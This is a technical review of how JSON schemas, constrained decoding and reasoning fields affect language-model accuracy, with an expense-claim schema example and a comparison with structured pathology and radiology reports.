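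Better support comes from models that write a reasoning trace before the formatted answer. Most of the accuracy loss on reasoning tasks disappeared with the trace, even though the prompt still asked for JSON. The traces were about as long as those before free-form answers to the same questions, and fewer than 3% of their sentences mentioned the format. The loss also disappeared with two-pass formatting. If the format request alone confused the model, the trace should not have helped so much. The request seems to lower accuracy by changing the visible working when the model has no other working.

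For the dinner claim, a model with only an "evidence" field might write "Receipt of 12 March" and go straight to the decision, even though it would have counted the diners if it had been writing in prose.

### Difficulty, schema size and token limits

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that formats are harmless in themselves but cause problems when a model has little capacity to spare. The experiments used a much heavier schema, with fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a verification, and the final answer. Its instructions were 1,774 characters long, compared with 82 for the free-form prompt. Because a long prompt might do harm by itself, Fan added a control that earlier studies lacked, a 1,280-character prompt asking for the same analysis in ordinary prose.

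On 100 of the hardest problems from the MATH collection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89% with each of three prompts (plain, detailed prose and JSON). Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with the plain prompt, 80.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 52.5% with JSON. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3%, 53.7% and 34.3%, in the same order. On the much easier GSM8K, none of the four models tested lost more than 4 points in JSON.

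The 36-point loss for Haiku is one of the largest in this literature, but it is mostly due to the token limit. Fan limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, and Haiku reached that limit in 49% of its JSON answers, usually before giving a result. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 84.0%, which is 4.7 points below its free-form accuracy. That is also higher than the 80.7% it scored in detailed prose under the tighter limit, so it is doubtful whether any loss specific to JSON remains. The first result is still relevant because real applications also have token limits and a verbose schema uses them up, but a developer can fix the problem by raising the limit.

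GPT-4o-mini is the more informative case because it never hit the limit, and raising the limit did not help. Its answers were also longer in JSON than in free-form text, with medians of 852 and 752 tokens. If the format crowded out reasoning here, it must have done so by filling the answer with restated facts and redundant fields. That would fit Lee and colleagues' account only if accuracy depends on the amount of useful working rather than the length of the whole output.

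When Fan varied the schema, its size turned out to matter a great deal:

| Schema | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free-form) | 86.0% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| Answer only | 89.7% | 17.0% | 53.7% |
| One reasoning field and the answer | 90.3% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| Structured steps | 86.0% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
| Full nested schema | 55.3% | 42.3% | 36.3% |

Putting the reasoning in a single field did not reduce accuracy in any of these models. GPT-4o's accuracy collapsed with an answer-only schema because the schema removed the reasoning altogether, not because the model had to reason inside a format. Haiku's accuracy did not fall with that schema, perhaps because Fan requested the format but did not enforce it, so the model could work through the problem before starting the JSON.

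The idea of spare capacity is harder to test than these results suggest. Haiku and Sonnet were equally accurate in free-form text, yet only Haiku's accuracy collapsed inside the format, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of spare capacity. Fan points out that Sonnet needed a median of 94 tokens for problems that took Haiku 665, which explains the truncation but little about GPT-4o-mini. When Fan later repeated the test of Sonnet with the full schema, it scored 60% and 63%, down from 93%. Fan attributes this to a change in Anthropic's service, because Sonnet's other scores stayed the same. That may be right, but outsiders can't check it, and a drop of at least 30 points in the condition under study weakens the claim that strong models are immune.

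Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in these experiments, scored 96.2% in free-form text and 91.0% in JSON on 133 problems from AIME, a demanding high-school mathematics competition. It got ten problems wrong only in JSON and three only in free-form text, a difference that chance could produce about one time in eleven. Fan found a similar loss of 4 points on science questions, which was not significant either. The two results combined are significant, but Fan chose that combination after seeing the data, and the significance disappears when a third, very hard test is included. This evidence makes a small loss of accuracy in the best models plausible but does not establish it.

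A causal analysis of GPT-4o also found that formats rarely affect answer quality by themselves. Because a change of format usually brings a change of instructions, *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers five possible causal relationships between the instruction, the format and the quality of the answer. It tests which one fits the data in each of 48 scenarios built from eight reasoning tasks. Simple accuracy comparisons suggested gains in some scenarios and losses in others, but the causal analysis found no effect of the format in 43 of the 48. In three of the other five, the wording of the instructions was involved. OpenAI's o3, which writes a reasoning trace, was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o.

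Failing to find a causal effect doesn't prove there is none, and GPT-4o is an old model. Still, the result agrees quite well with the table above, where GPT-4o loses nothing with a light schema and 14 points with a heavy one. Both schemas are JSON, so the difference must come from what they require.

### When enforcement does most of the damage

Two studies from 2026 attribute the loss to the decoder. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three very small models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, that might run on a phone. When asked for JSON, they answered 19.7% of simple arithmetic, logic and tracking questions correctly. When the decoder enforced a schema with room only for the answer, their accuracy fell to 11.0%, although one of the three, SmolLM2, improved. A slightly larger model, with 3 billion parameters, fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

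These figures measure the decoder's contribution. They are not a format tax as defined so far, because the baseline is a format request rather than a free-form answer. But the enforced schema also removed the space for working. On two-step arithmetic problems, accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3%. Only a third of the answers were valid JSON when the format was requested but not enforced, so the models may well have written out some steps that the schema would have blocked. If so, the loss comes from the missing reasoning field, as it did for GPT-4o in Fan's answer-only test.

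Ray also reports how often an answer was both correct and usable by a program. Enforcement lowered that share only slightly, from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many of the right answers in the unenforced runs came in broken JSON. But it also turned many visibly broken outputs into valid ones with wrong contents, which raised the share of outputs that were valid but wrong from 49.5% to 88.9%.

In one test in *The Constraint Tax*, a model had to turn meeting requests into tool calls with a date, a time, a duration, an attendee and a topic. It got 91.5% of 200 calls right when it was only asked to follow the format, but 48.0% when the format was enforced, although every output in both conditions was valid. Of the 104 errors under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration. For example, the model entered 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

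By Nguyen and colleagues' proof, masking alone should not cause this drop. Without enforcement, the model wrote correct, valid calls 91.5% of the time. If the grammar had allowed those same strings and the prompt was the same, accuracy under enforcement could not have fallen below roughly that level. So the grammar probably excluded them, for instance by requiring a field order or spacing that a validator ignores, or else the software did something other than plain masking. A software fault would also fit the oddly specific errors. Ray found that SmolLM2's accuracy differed between two programs that enforce schemas, and had to patch one of them to get it to run. Ray therefore treats the results as properties of the whole system, not of the model.

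The other result comes from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), a book about measuring models in practice. Verma compares free-form answers, JSON that is requested but not enforced, and enforced JSON on 200 GSM8K questions, with five runs each and no separate reasoning trace.

| Model | Free-form | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
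| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for the format raised accuracy for two of the models and lowered Llama's by 3.4 points. Enforcing the format lowered Qwen's accuracy by 1.2 points and Llama's by 25.3. The figure for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, is noisier. Verma concludes that the loss comes from the decoder and that its size has to be measured for each model.

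The same reasoning as for the calendar applies to Llama. If the prompt was identical and the mask worked as intended, at least 25 of the 80 points Llama scored when the format was only requested must have come from outputs that the grammar forbade. Llama may have worked through the problem before starting the JSON, or written its JSON in a way the grammar did not accept. In the former case, the request seemed to reduce accuracy only slightly because Llama did not fully comply with it, and the decoder then caused the format's whole accuracy loss at once. This could reconcile Verma's results with those of Lee and colleagues, who found that most of the loss came from the request. But the results for their six models give this explanation little support. SmolLM3, which produced valid output only 36% of the time without enforcement, lost no more accuracy to the decoder than models that complied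 twice as often.

Verma also describes a false alarm that should make readers cautious about large effects. In the first run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27% in free-form text, although it normally solves more than 90% of these problems, and the format appeared to make a difference of 27 points. The model wrote long reasoning traces that hit the token limit before it reached an answer. With the traces switched off, the effect disappeared. The same mistake inflated Haiku's loss in JSON, but here it lowered the free-form baseline.

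### What could explain the conflict

The studies measure different things under similar names:

| Study | Models | Room for working | Baseline | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Six open models, 3 to 32 billion parameters | One reasoning field | Free-form answer | −3.9 from the request, −1.6 from the decoder |
| Fan | Haiku 4.5 | Long nested schema, request only | Free-form answer | −36.2, or −4.7 with a higher token limit |
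| Fan | GPT-4o-mini | Long nested schema, request only | Free-form answer | −28.0 |
| Ray | Three models under 2 billion parameters | None | JSON request | −8.7 from the decoder |
| Verma | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B | Not clear | JSON request | −25.3 and −1.2 from the decoder |

Some models appear in more than one study, which helps identify the causes. Haiku 4.5 gained slightly from JSON in the experiments of Lee and colleagues but lost 36 points in Fan's. Lee and colleagues used a two-part format and a limit of 8,192 tokens. With a comparably light schema or the same token limit, the loss in Fan's experiments disappears or nearly disappears, so the two results don't really conflict.

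Qwen3-8B lost 9 points on competition mathematics when asked for JSON, but gained 4 on GSM8K. A natural explanation is that the competition problems are harder, which fits Fan's finding that all models cope with JSON on easy problems. GPT-4o-mini also lost more on harder problems. Tam and colleagues had measured a loss of about 3 points on GSM8K with an enforced schema, whereas the model lost 28 on hard problems when asked for the full nested schema. Many developers test their schemas on simple cases, so they would miss a loss that appears only on harder problems.

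Llama's 25-point loss fits least well with the other results. GSM8K is easy, and Kurt found no loss on it when enforcing a format in the closely related Llama-3-8B. Nguyen and colleagues also tested that older model and saw no harm from the decoder when the prompt matched the expected format. The loss may be peculiar to Llama-3.1, but a mismatch between prompt and grammar seems more likely to me than a general weakness of the Llama family.

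None of these studies includes a model released in the second half of 2026, and as of early December no accuracy test of such models appears to exist. The most recent experiments, by Nguyen and colleagues, stop at the Qwen3.5 models of February 2026. The year's broadest survey, *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), measured the variety of answers rather than their accuracy. It gave the models open requests such as "Name a tree" and found that their answers became somewhat more uniform when they had to reply in a data format instead of prose, so a format can influence what a model writes even when no answer is wrong. Only six models changed significantly when analysed individually, all towards the most common answer.

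How much accuracy the newest models lose can therefore only be extrapolated from tests of other models. The loss may be close to zero with a short JSON schema, since three commercial models lost nothing when asked to use a format. But those models are small, and Lee and colleagues caution that four commercial models from three companies are too few to generalise from. Opus 4.7 may have lost 5 points with a long schema on problems near the limit of what it could solve, but nobody has yet repeated that test on its successors.

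## Schemas that preserve or improve a model's reasoning

If a format lowers accuracy mainly by shortening or displacing a model's reasoning, a developer can keep the schema and give the model somewhere else to reason. Researchers have tested several designs that do this by letting the model reason before it answers. In most tests, these designs recover much of the lost accuracy, though some need a second model call or control over the decoder.

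### A reasoning field before the answer field

The easiest change is to add a free-text field for reasoning and put it before the answer. Reasoning written after the answer can't change it. Programs look up JSON fields by name, so the order doesn't affect them.

The effect can be large when the model has nowhere else to write out its reasoning. Fan found a large effect for GPT-4o on hard mathematics problems after adding one reasoning field to an answer-only schema. Fan did not test the same fields with the answer first, but a model that must answer before reasoning is in much the same position as one with an answer-only schema.

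Tool calls often lack such a field. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to answer through a tool call, the model had to put everything it wrote into the call's inputs. It solved 10% of the problems, compared with 60% in free-form text, and wrote less than half as much. When Fan let the model choose whether to use the tool, accuracy rose to 57%, but it made the call on only 8 of 100 problems. Given the same choice, GPT-4o wrote text and a tool call together in 70 of 100 answers and was as accurate as in free-form text. Anthropic's interface lets a model write text before a tool call, and Haiku 4.5 scored 88% that way, compared with 87% in free-form text. A developer who needs an agent to make a difficult decision should therefore let it write text before the call and check that it then makes the call.

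### Formatting in a second call

With a reasoning field, the model still reasons inside the format, where many open models reason worse. Two-pass formatting moves the reasoning outside the format. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, it significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, compared with writing the formatted answer in one pass, and significantly reduced it in 2. The average gain was 6.8 points. Mathematics benefited most, with significant improvements in 19 of 24 combinations, against 13 of 24 for logic puzzles and 10 of 24 for science.

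Some two-pass scores were higher than the free-form ones. Qwen3-8B did 7 points better on the science questions, although reformatting adds no knowledge. The second call may state an answer that the first had left unclear. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Thinking Before Constraining*. They extracted answers from identical reasoning in two ways. Llama-3-8B scored 66% on GSM8K when a program searched for a fixed phrase and 75% when a second model read the text.

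Two-pass formatting also helps with writing, though less reliably. Asking for LaTeX lowered Qwen3-32B's quality score by 6.8 points out of 100 and Qwen3-8B's by 13.7. With a second call for the formatting, the losses shrank to 0.5 and 6.1 points. Lee and colleagues report that the second call makes the wait longer and roughly doubles the number of tokens.

Fan tested a cheaper variant, called delayed formatting, in which one prompt tells the model to think in ordinary prose and then write the JSON. These are the results on the 100 hard mathematics problems:

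| Model | Free-form | JSON from the start | Prose first, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |

Delayed formatting recovered 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. The GPT-4o-mini result is more convincing, because a higher token limit alone had removed most of Haiku's loss. GPT-4o did better with delayed formatting than in free-form text, perhaps because the longer prompt included more guidance on how to proceed.

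### Drafting first, then constraining

Two-pass formatting guarantees a valid result only if the decoder enforces the schema in the second call. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* studies this combination, which it calls draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model writes an unconstrained draft, which is added to the prompt for a constrained answer. With a solution already in the prompt, the model is more likely to produce the required JSON even without enforcement, so masking the disallowed tokens removes less probability. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the share of probability on allowed tokens rose from 0.46 to 0.82.

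Drafting raised average accuracy across six models and four tasks from 32.9% to 43.5%, counting only answers that were both correct and valid. The extra tokens could explain some of that gain, but an 8-billion-parameter model limited to 900 total tokens under either method still scored 32.2% with a draft and 28.6% without. On the MATH-500 problems, drafting added 13% to 46% to the running time, depending on the model.

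The final answer is also rarely better than the draft. In the four models examined, the constrained step turned a wrong draft into a right answer at most 3.3% of the time, and it kept a correct draft correct only 73% to 84% of the time. Qwen2.5-14B's drafts solved 76.0% of the MATH-500 problems, but its final answers solved only 58.6%. That is a large loss for a step that should only copy the answer, and Lee and colleagues found almost no loss on the same problems with newer models. Differences in grading may explain part of the gap between the two papers' results. The papers also disagree about the cause of the original loss, which *The Hidden Cost* attributes mostly to the mask.

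Separating drafting from formatting also lets a small model do the formatting. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter model drafting for a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored about 91%, while a single 14-billion-parameter model under constrained decoding scored 86%. A developer can also take a vote across several drafts before masking any tokens, which avoids the distorted votes that masked samples can produce. Using 13 drafts instead of one raised average accuracy on GSM8K from 78% to 83%.

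### A thinking phase before the structured answer

Many models can reason freely in a trace that the schema does not restrict. This takes one call and needs no change to the prompt. In tests by Lee and colleagues, switching the trace on significantly improved results in 43 of 72 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average, and significantly worsened them in 11. In mathematics, it helped in 22 of 24 comparisons and significantly worsened results in none.

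Eight of the 11 losses were on logic puzzles, and formats may have had little to do with those eight. OLMo 3 7B's free-form accuracy on the puzzles also fell when it wrote a trace, from 69% to 52%. Each output was limited to 8,192 tokens, so long traces may have left no room for an answer. When a second call formatted the result, the score rose by 14 points, as we would expect if that call could finish an answer cut off by the limit. Developers who turn on traces should therefore also raise the token limit.

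Reasoning traces did not reduce the loss from formatting on writing tasks. Asking for LaTeX lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 8.4 points with a trace and 6.8 without. A model can work out a sum in its trace and copy the result, but an essay's quality depends on the final text, which the model still has to compose in the required format.

There is little evidence for the strongest models. Fan reports that Opus 4.7 scored 5.3 points lower in JSON on AIME problems without extended thinking, and 2.3 points lower with it. Neither gap is statistically significant.

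### Switching to the schema at a trigger token

A decoder can also leave the output unconstrained until the model finishes reasoning. In Nguyen and colleagues' version, called In-Writing, the model writes freely while the software checks for a trigger token. When the trigger appears, the software starts masking tokens that would violate the schema, and the model fills in the schema with its reasoning still in context.

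One version started enforcing the schema at either an opening brace or the token that ends an answer. When a brace appeared in the middle of a calculation, the mask cut the reasoning short. On GSM8K, this version did more than 30% worse than one that reacted only to the end-of-answer token, which let the model finish reasoning before the schema began.

The mask can also put the answer in the required format. In one example, a question about dancers who swap partners has five options labelled A to E. The model's prose ends with a name, "Helga", but the schema requires a letter, so the model writes "A", which is correct. Two of its reasoning steps are wrong, but the JSON doesn't show these errors because it contains only the letter.

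In January 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported gains of up to 32% for In-Writing over CRANE, Banerjee and colleagues' method of alternating between free and constrained text. They took CRANE's scores from the CRANE paper but graded their own outputs by hand, so the comparison may overstate In-Writing's advantage. Their October paper gives a fairer comparison because it enforces the schema in all three designs and uses a prompt suited to each. It tests the models on GSM8K and a harder, eight-name version of Last Letter.

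| Model | GSM8K: inside JSON | GSM8K: two-pass | GSM8K: trigger | Eight letters: inside JSON | Eight letters: two-pass | Eight letters: trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 71.8% | 77.1% | 77.8% | 2.4% | 31.9% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 39.6% | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 69.9% | 72.1% | 74.9% | 20.4% | 36.5% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.6% | 90.6% | 91.8% | 63.1% | 59.6% | 64.8% |
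| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9% | 92.6% | 93.9% | 62.7% | 68.2% | 70.5% |

The trigger usually scores highest, although many of the differences on the eight-letter task are smaller than the variation between prompts. It roughly matched or beat two-pass formatting, even though the latter used a larger model for the second call. Reasoning inside JSON lowers accuracy slightly on the easy problems and more on the hard ones, but the wording of the prompt can matter as much as the design. Qwen3.5-9B's 77% average on the original Last Letter task inside JSON appears to come from the January experiments, in which the prompt specified plain text while the decoder enforced JSON. With a prompt that specified JSON, Nguyen and colleagues measured 89%, compared with 93% for the trigger.

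The schema itself adds fewer than 15 tokens to an answer, but the total increase is larger because the model reasons at greater length outside JSON. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B wrote about 285 tokens with the trigger and 184 inside JSON. The method also requires control over the decoder, which in practice means running an open model. Customers of a commercial service can get much the same effect by having the model write a reasoning trace before the enforced answer.

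### Ruling out impossible answers

Unlike these designs, which aim to avoid a loss, a validity constraint can produce a gain because it uses something the developer knows about the task. Nguyen and colleagues allowed only whole numbers from 0 to 999 on AIME, where every answer has that form, and exactly four letters on the four-name version of Last Letter. With the trigger method, Llama-3-8B scored 53.6% on Last Letter both without a mask and when the decoder enforced only the JSON format. The four-letter rule raised its score to 71.0%.

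In one recorded output, the model correctly listed o, y, a and a as the last letters of "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca", but then wrote "oya". The four-letter rule forces it to add another letter, and its own working makes "a" the likely choice. In another case, the model wrote "h e n e", and the constraint produced "hene". A lenient grader would have accepted the spaced version, so part of the gain comes from tidier formatting rather than better reasoning. Larger models gained less because they made fewer slips. For Qwen3.5-27B, the constraint added 1 point with four names and about 4 with eight.

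A constraint on length or range still allows wrong answers that have the right length or fall within the range. It also removes a visible sign of error. If a question calls for one letter from each of four names, a three-letter answer is obviously wrong, and a program could reject it and ask again. Under the constraint, a model that has misread one of the names gives a wrong answer with four letters, which the same check would miss. Validity constraints therefore work best when the model reasons correctly but makes a mistake in writing down the result.

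### When required structure helps the reasoning

A schema can also influence how a model works through a problem. Nguyen and colleagues tested a minimal version by forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step". On GSM8K, the phrase added 1 to 2.5 points for the three weakest of seven models and made almost no difference to the rest. On AIME 2026, Qwen3.5-27B gained 2.4 points, but Qwen3.5-4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%, or about two problems out of 30. AIME has too few problems to show whether the phrase helps, and models that already reason step by step have little to gain from the instruction.

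The logic puzzles used by Lee and colleagues show larger benefits, with a different cause in each model:

- **OLMo 3.1 32B** gave up on 16% of the puzzles in free-form text and guessed without any reasoning. A format with a required reasoning field prevented this. When Lee and colleagues excluded the guesses, three of its four gains disappeared or turned into losses.
- **Nemotron 3 Nano** tended to begin its free-form answers with a table, which it filled in before it had worked through the clues. JSON made it reason in sequence first.
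- **GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast** gained between 1 and 14 points on the puzzles when asked for a format. Lee and colleagues read 100 of the cases that each model got right only with a format, and found that most of the free-form failures were real errors of reasoning.

Lee and colleagues regard these gains as specific to the models, not as a general benefit of structure. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok showed no comparable gains on science or mathematics. But the OLMo case supports the practical rule that a required field can make a model do work it sometimes skips.

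A more detailed template seems to help with some kinds of problems and hurt with others. With Fan's long schema, Haiku 4.5 scored 15 points higher on law questions and 13 points lower on physics, with 100 questions in each subject. Fan suggests that going through the options one by one helps with law questions, whereas physics needs a continuous derivation. Checking an expense claim against a list of rules is more like the law questions, so a template might help there, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one run on one model.

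Making a model state its premises and evidence in separate fields before it concludes does not by itself produce good premises. Fan's long schema, which did something similar, lowered most models' accuracy on hard mathematics. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* uses a stricter template, in which models had to translate premises and a conclusion into formal logic so that a theorem prover could check whether the conclusion followed. Almost no answers were usable without enforcement, and the best model got 32% right with a draft and enforcement. These models are small and old, and a current model would probably do much better.

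### A better schema for the expense claim

Suppose the company that checks expense claims had started with this schema, and that its model writes no reasoning trace:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "decision":   {"type": "string", "enum": ["approve", "reject"]},
    "confidence": {"type": "number"},
    "amount":     {"type": "number"},
    "rule":       {"type": "string"}
  },
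  "required": ["decision", "confidence", "amount", "rule"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The model has to approve or reject the 84-euro dinner before it has written anything about the limit of 60 euros per person or the two covers on the receipt. A better version would be:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "working":        {"type": "string"},
    "amount":         {"type": "number", "minimum": 0},
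    "rule":           {"type": "string",
                       "enum": ["4.1", "4.2", "4.3", "5.1", "none"]},
    "evidence":       {"type": ["string", "null"]},
    "open_questions": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
    "decision":       {"type": "string",
                       "enum": ["approve", "reject", "refer"]}
  },
  "required": ["working", "amount", "rule", "evidence",
               "open_questions", "decision"],
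  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

If rule 5.1 is the hospitality rule, the model might now answer:

```json
{
  "working": "Dinner on 12 March, 84 euros. Rule 4.2 allows 60 euros per person per day. The receipt lists two covers, so the limit is 120 euros. The claim does not name the second guest. If the guest was a client, rule 5.1 applies and a manager had to agree beforehand.",
  "amount": 84.00,
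  "rule": "4.2",
  "evidence": "Receipt of 12 March, one dinner, two covers",
  "open_questions": "Was the second guest a colleague or a client?",
  "decision": "refer"
}
```

The "working" field comes first and the decision last, so the model can count the diners before it decides. Judging by Fan's comparison of light and heavy schemas, one free-text field is enough.

The list of rules is a validity constraint that prevents the model from citing a nonexistent rule. The list has to be complete, so it includes "none" for claims that fit no rule. The minimum keeps the amount from being negative, but the schema can't check the amount against the receipt. A few lines of code can do that after the model has answered.

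"Refer" gives the model a third option when it lacks the facts to approve or reject. The "evidence" field can be null when the receipt is unreadable. The "open_questions" field comes before the decision so that a doubt can still affect the outcome. None of the experiments above tested such a field, so the only argument for it is that the model writes it before the decision.

The schema no longer includes a confidence value because nothing tied it to the model's accuracy. If the company needs a number for sorting claims, it could put the field back, after the decision, and compare its values with the outcomes of past reviews.

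If the model writes a reasoning trace, the "working" field matters less for accuracy, and the company could shorten it to a brief explanation for the reviewer. Either way, the company should compare the schemas on both simple and difficult claims.

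## What fixed report formats do in pathology and radiology

Pathologists and radiologists have been comparing fixed report formats with prose for more than twenty years, and their studies provide much evidence about the people who fill in and read these forms.

A pathologist examines tissue that a surgeon has removed, and a radiologist examines scans and X-rays. Both send a written report to the doctor who decides on treatment. Traditionally they dictated these reports as prose, which pathologists call narrative reports and radiologists call free-text reports. Structured reports replace the prose with fixed fields.

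Completeness is easy to confuse with diagnostic accuracy, which is how well a report's statements match the patient's condition. If a pathologist overlooks a blood vessel full of tumour cells and writes "vascular invasion: not identified", the report is complete on that item but wrong.

### How an empty field exposes an omission

By late 2015, researchers had published at least 33 studies comparing narrative and structured pathology reports on solid tumours. Thirteen of the 14 that measured overall completeness found that structured reports were more complete. In the other study, the template offered fewer options than the pathologists had been using in prose. The benefit varied by item. Prose reports on bowel cancer almost always gave the tumour's type and depth, but they often left out whether it had spread along nerves or small vessels and how close it came to the edge of the removed tissue.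 All 33 studies were observational, and several hospitals introduced their templates along with audits or training, so the format may not explain all of the improvement.

A template seems able to make reports more complete without expensive software. *Impact of template-based synoptic reporting on completeness of surgical pathology reports* (Schaad, Berezowska et al., 2023) describes a system at the University of Bern that was little more than a text snippet. It listed the items that the College of American Pathologists requires, one per line, and the pathologists dictated or typed the answers. Schaad and colleagues compared 200 prose reports from just before the change with 200 template reports from after it, half on colon cancer and half on lung cancer, skipping the first three months to let the pathologists get used to the templates. The share of required items present rose from 77% to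 98%.

The lung cancer reports show where the gain came from:

| Item | Prose reports that state it | Template reports that state it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of tumour | 100% | 100% |
| Whether the surgeon removed the whole tumour | 98% | 99% |
| Margin at the airway | 30% | 99% |
| Margin at the blood vessels | 23% | 99% |
| Margin in the lung tissue | 3% | 100% |
| Whether there was one tumour or several | 9% | 98% |
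| Additional findings (optional) | 86% | 59% |

The prose reports nearly always gave the overall status of the margins but seldom listed each cut edge separately. Some of the gain therefore comes from stating what a surgeon might have inferred. The colon cancer reports improved less because the Bern pathologists had already been dictating them from a standard text. Every item in that text appeared in more than 90% of the prose reports. Three items missing from it appeared in 7% to 13% of the prose reports and 86% to 99% of the template reports.

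Schaad and colleagues also took a real prose report on a colon tumour and copied its contents into the template. The original reads smoothly and seems complete, covering the tumour's type, size, spread and margins. In the template, the entry for "macroscopic tumor perforation", a hole in the bowel wall visible without a microscope, is blank. To notice that gap in the prose, a reader would have to know every required item and check the text for each. The template makes the gap visible to the surgeon, and to the pathologist before signing. The Bern templates also contained reminders that began with hash signs, and the laboratory's system did not accept a signature until the pathologist had deleted them all.

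Omissions in prose reports are also ambiguous. AuntMinnieEurope's *Clinicians glean more from structured radiology reports*, a trade article on a 2017 conference talk, cites an earlier survey in which half of clinicians believed that if a report didn't mention an organ, the radiologist hadn't looked at it. Many radiologists leave an organ out because it looked normal. If a pathology report doesn't mention perforation, the surgeon can't tell whether the pathologist looked for it and found none or forgot to look.

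This mechanism works only if the field can be left empty. Schaad and colleagues argue that a system should sometimes accept an incomplete report, because a pathologist may have no answer to give. The expense schema allows "null" for the same reason.

The mechanism also covers only the items on the list. "Additional findings" was the only line that pathologists filled in less often with the template, in both lung and colon cancer. Schaad and colleagues suspect that a note in the template caused this by telling pathologists to delete the line if it did not apply. Some of the lost remarks may have had no clinical importance, but the drop in lung cancer, from 86% to 59%, is large.

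A field in a report template can sometimes change the examination as well as the report. To find out whether bowel cancer has spread, pathologists look for lymph nodes in the removed tissue, and international guidance calls for at least 12. All five studies that counted the nodes found a higher average after the hospital introduced structured reports. A field for the number of nodes examined may well prompt a pathologist who has found only eight to look for more. But surgical technique and training changed over the same years, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the increase, if any, came from the reports.

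### Rearranging a report adds nothing to it

The strongest recent evidence on the completeness of radiology reports comes from a randomised trial. Weimer, Künzel and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of structured reporting on the accuracy of head and neck sonographies*, assigned 128 participants in ultrasound courses to write either free-text or structured reports. Most were residents (doctors training in a specialty). Each participant received the patient history and ultrasound images for two cases from a set of ten. On average, the structured reports contained 72.4% of the expected items and the free-text reports contained 20.5%.

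The scoring probably explains part of that gap. The template followed the recommendations of the German Society for Ultrasound in Medicine, and specialists certified by the same society wrote the model reports from which Weimer and colleagues derived their scoring sheets. The template group therefore worked from headings that must have resembled the scoring sheets, while the other group had to guess how much detail the graders expected.

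The gap is wider still in *Structured reporting of dental panoramic images in a hospital-based radiology setting* (2026), which compares two reports on each of 50 X-rays of the whole jaw. Key features were missing from 96% of the free-text reports and 3% of the structured ones. But hospital radiologists wrote the free-text reports during their normal work, and a dentist wrote the structured ones later for the study. A dentist knows what other dentists want to read about teeth, so who wrote the reports could explain much of the gap.

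In a third study, *Structured reporting of B-mode, color Doppler, and CEUS in testicular tumor assessment*, Schnitzer, Biechele and colleagues (2026) converted 65 free-text ultrasound reports into structured ones without looking at the images again. Four urologists rated 97% of the structured reports easy to read, compared with 10% of the originals, but found key features missing about equally often in both. We should expect this, because an empty field can prompt someone to check for a missing feature, but they can only add it if they still have access to the images.

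Two-pass formatting has the same limitation. If a model never considers the second diner's identity in its free-form answer, the call that converts the answer into the schema has no basis for filling in "open_questions".

The urologists also trusted the structured versions slightly less, rating them 4.92 on average on a six-point scale, against 5.22 for the free text. Schnitzer and colleagues attribute this partly to gaps in the template, which had no fields for calcification or the pattern of blood vessels. In the dental study, readers trusted the structured reports more. Lim and colleagues worry that structure might raise trust without good reason, but it doesn't always raise trust, and readers who know what a report should contain may even trust it less when the template is poor.

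Hospitals can now use a language model to convert free-text reports into structured ones. In *Multidisciplinary attitudes towards LLM-structured oncologic CT reports* (2026), 66 readers from several medical disciplines rated free-text reports on cancer scans and versions that a model had structured. The structured versions scored better on 11 of 12 questions, especially those about clinical usefulness and how easy it was to find information. Such ratings don't measure whether the model transferred every finding correctly, and readers can't check this without seeing the original report.

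### When an "accuracy" score measures detail

Weimer and colleagues also report an average accuracy score of 77.3% for structured reports and 12.5% for free-text reports. This score probably doesn't measure correct diagnosis, because residents who had each performed about a hundred ultrasound examinations are unlikely to have been wrong about nearly everything when writing in prose.

The score is the share of points a report earned on a list drawn from the expert's model report. Some points were for details of the disease, such as the size and borders of a lump and the suspected diagnosis, and others were for stating that healthy structures were healthy. Suppose 10 of a list's 35 points concern a salivary gland tumour and the other 25 concern normal anatomy. A resident who got the tumour entirely wrong but declared everything else normal would score 71%, compared with 29% for one who described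 the tumour perfectly and wrote nothing else.

Weimer and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not measure diagnostic accuracy and that it may favour structured reports. They had told participants to report any structure that did not appear in the images as unremarkable. This made the cases comparable, but part of the score then came from entries about anatomy that nobody had seen. In a clinic, such an entry would mean that someone had filled in the form without doing the examination it describes.

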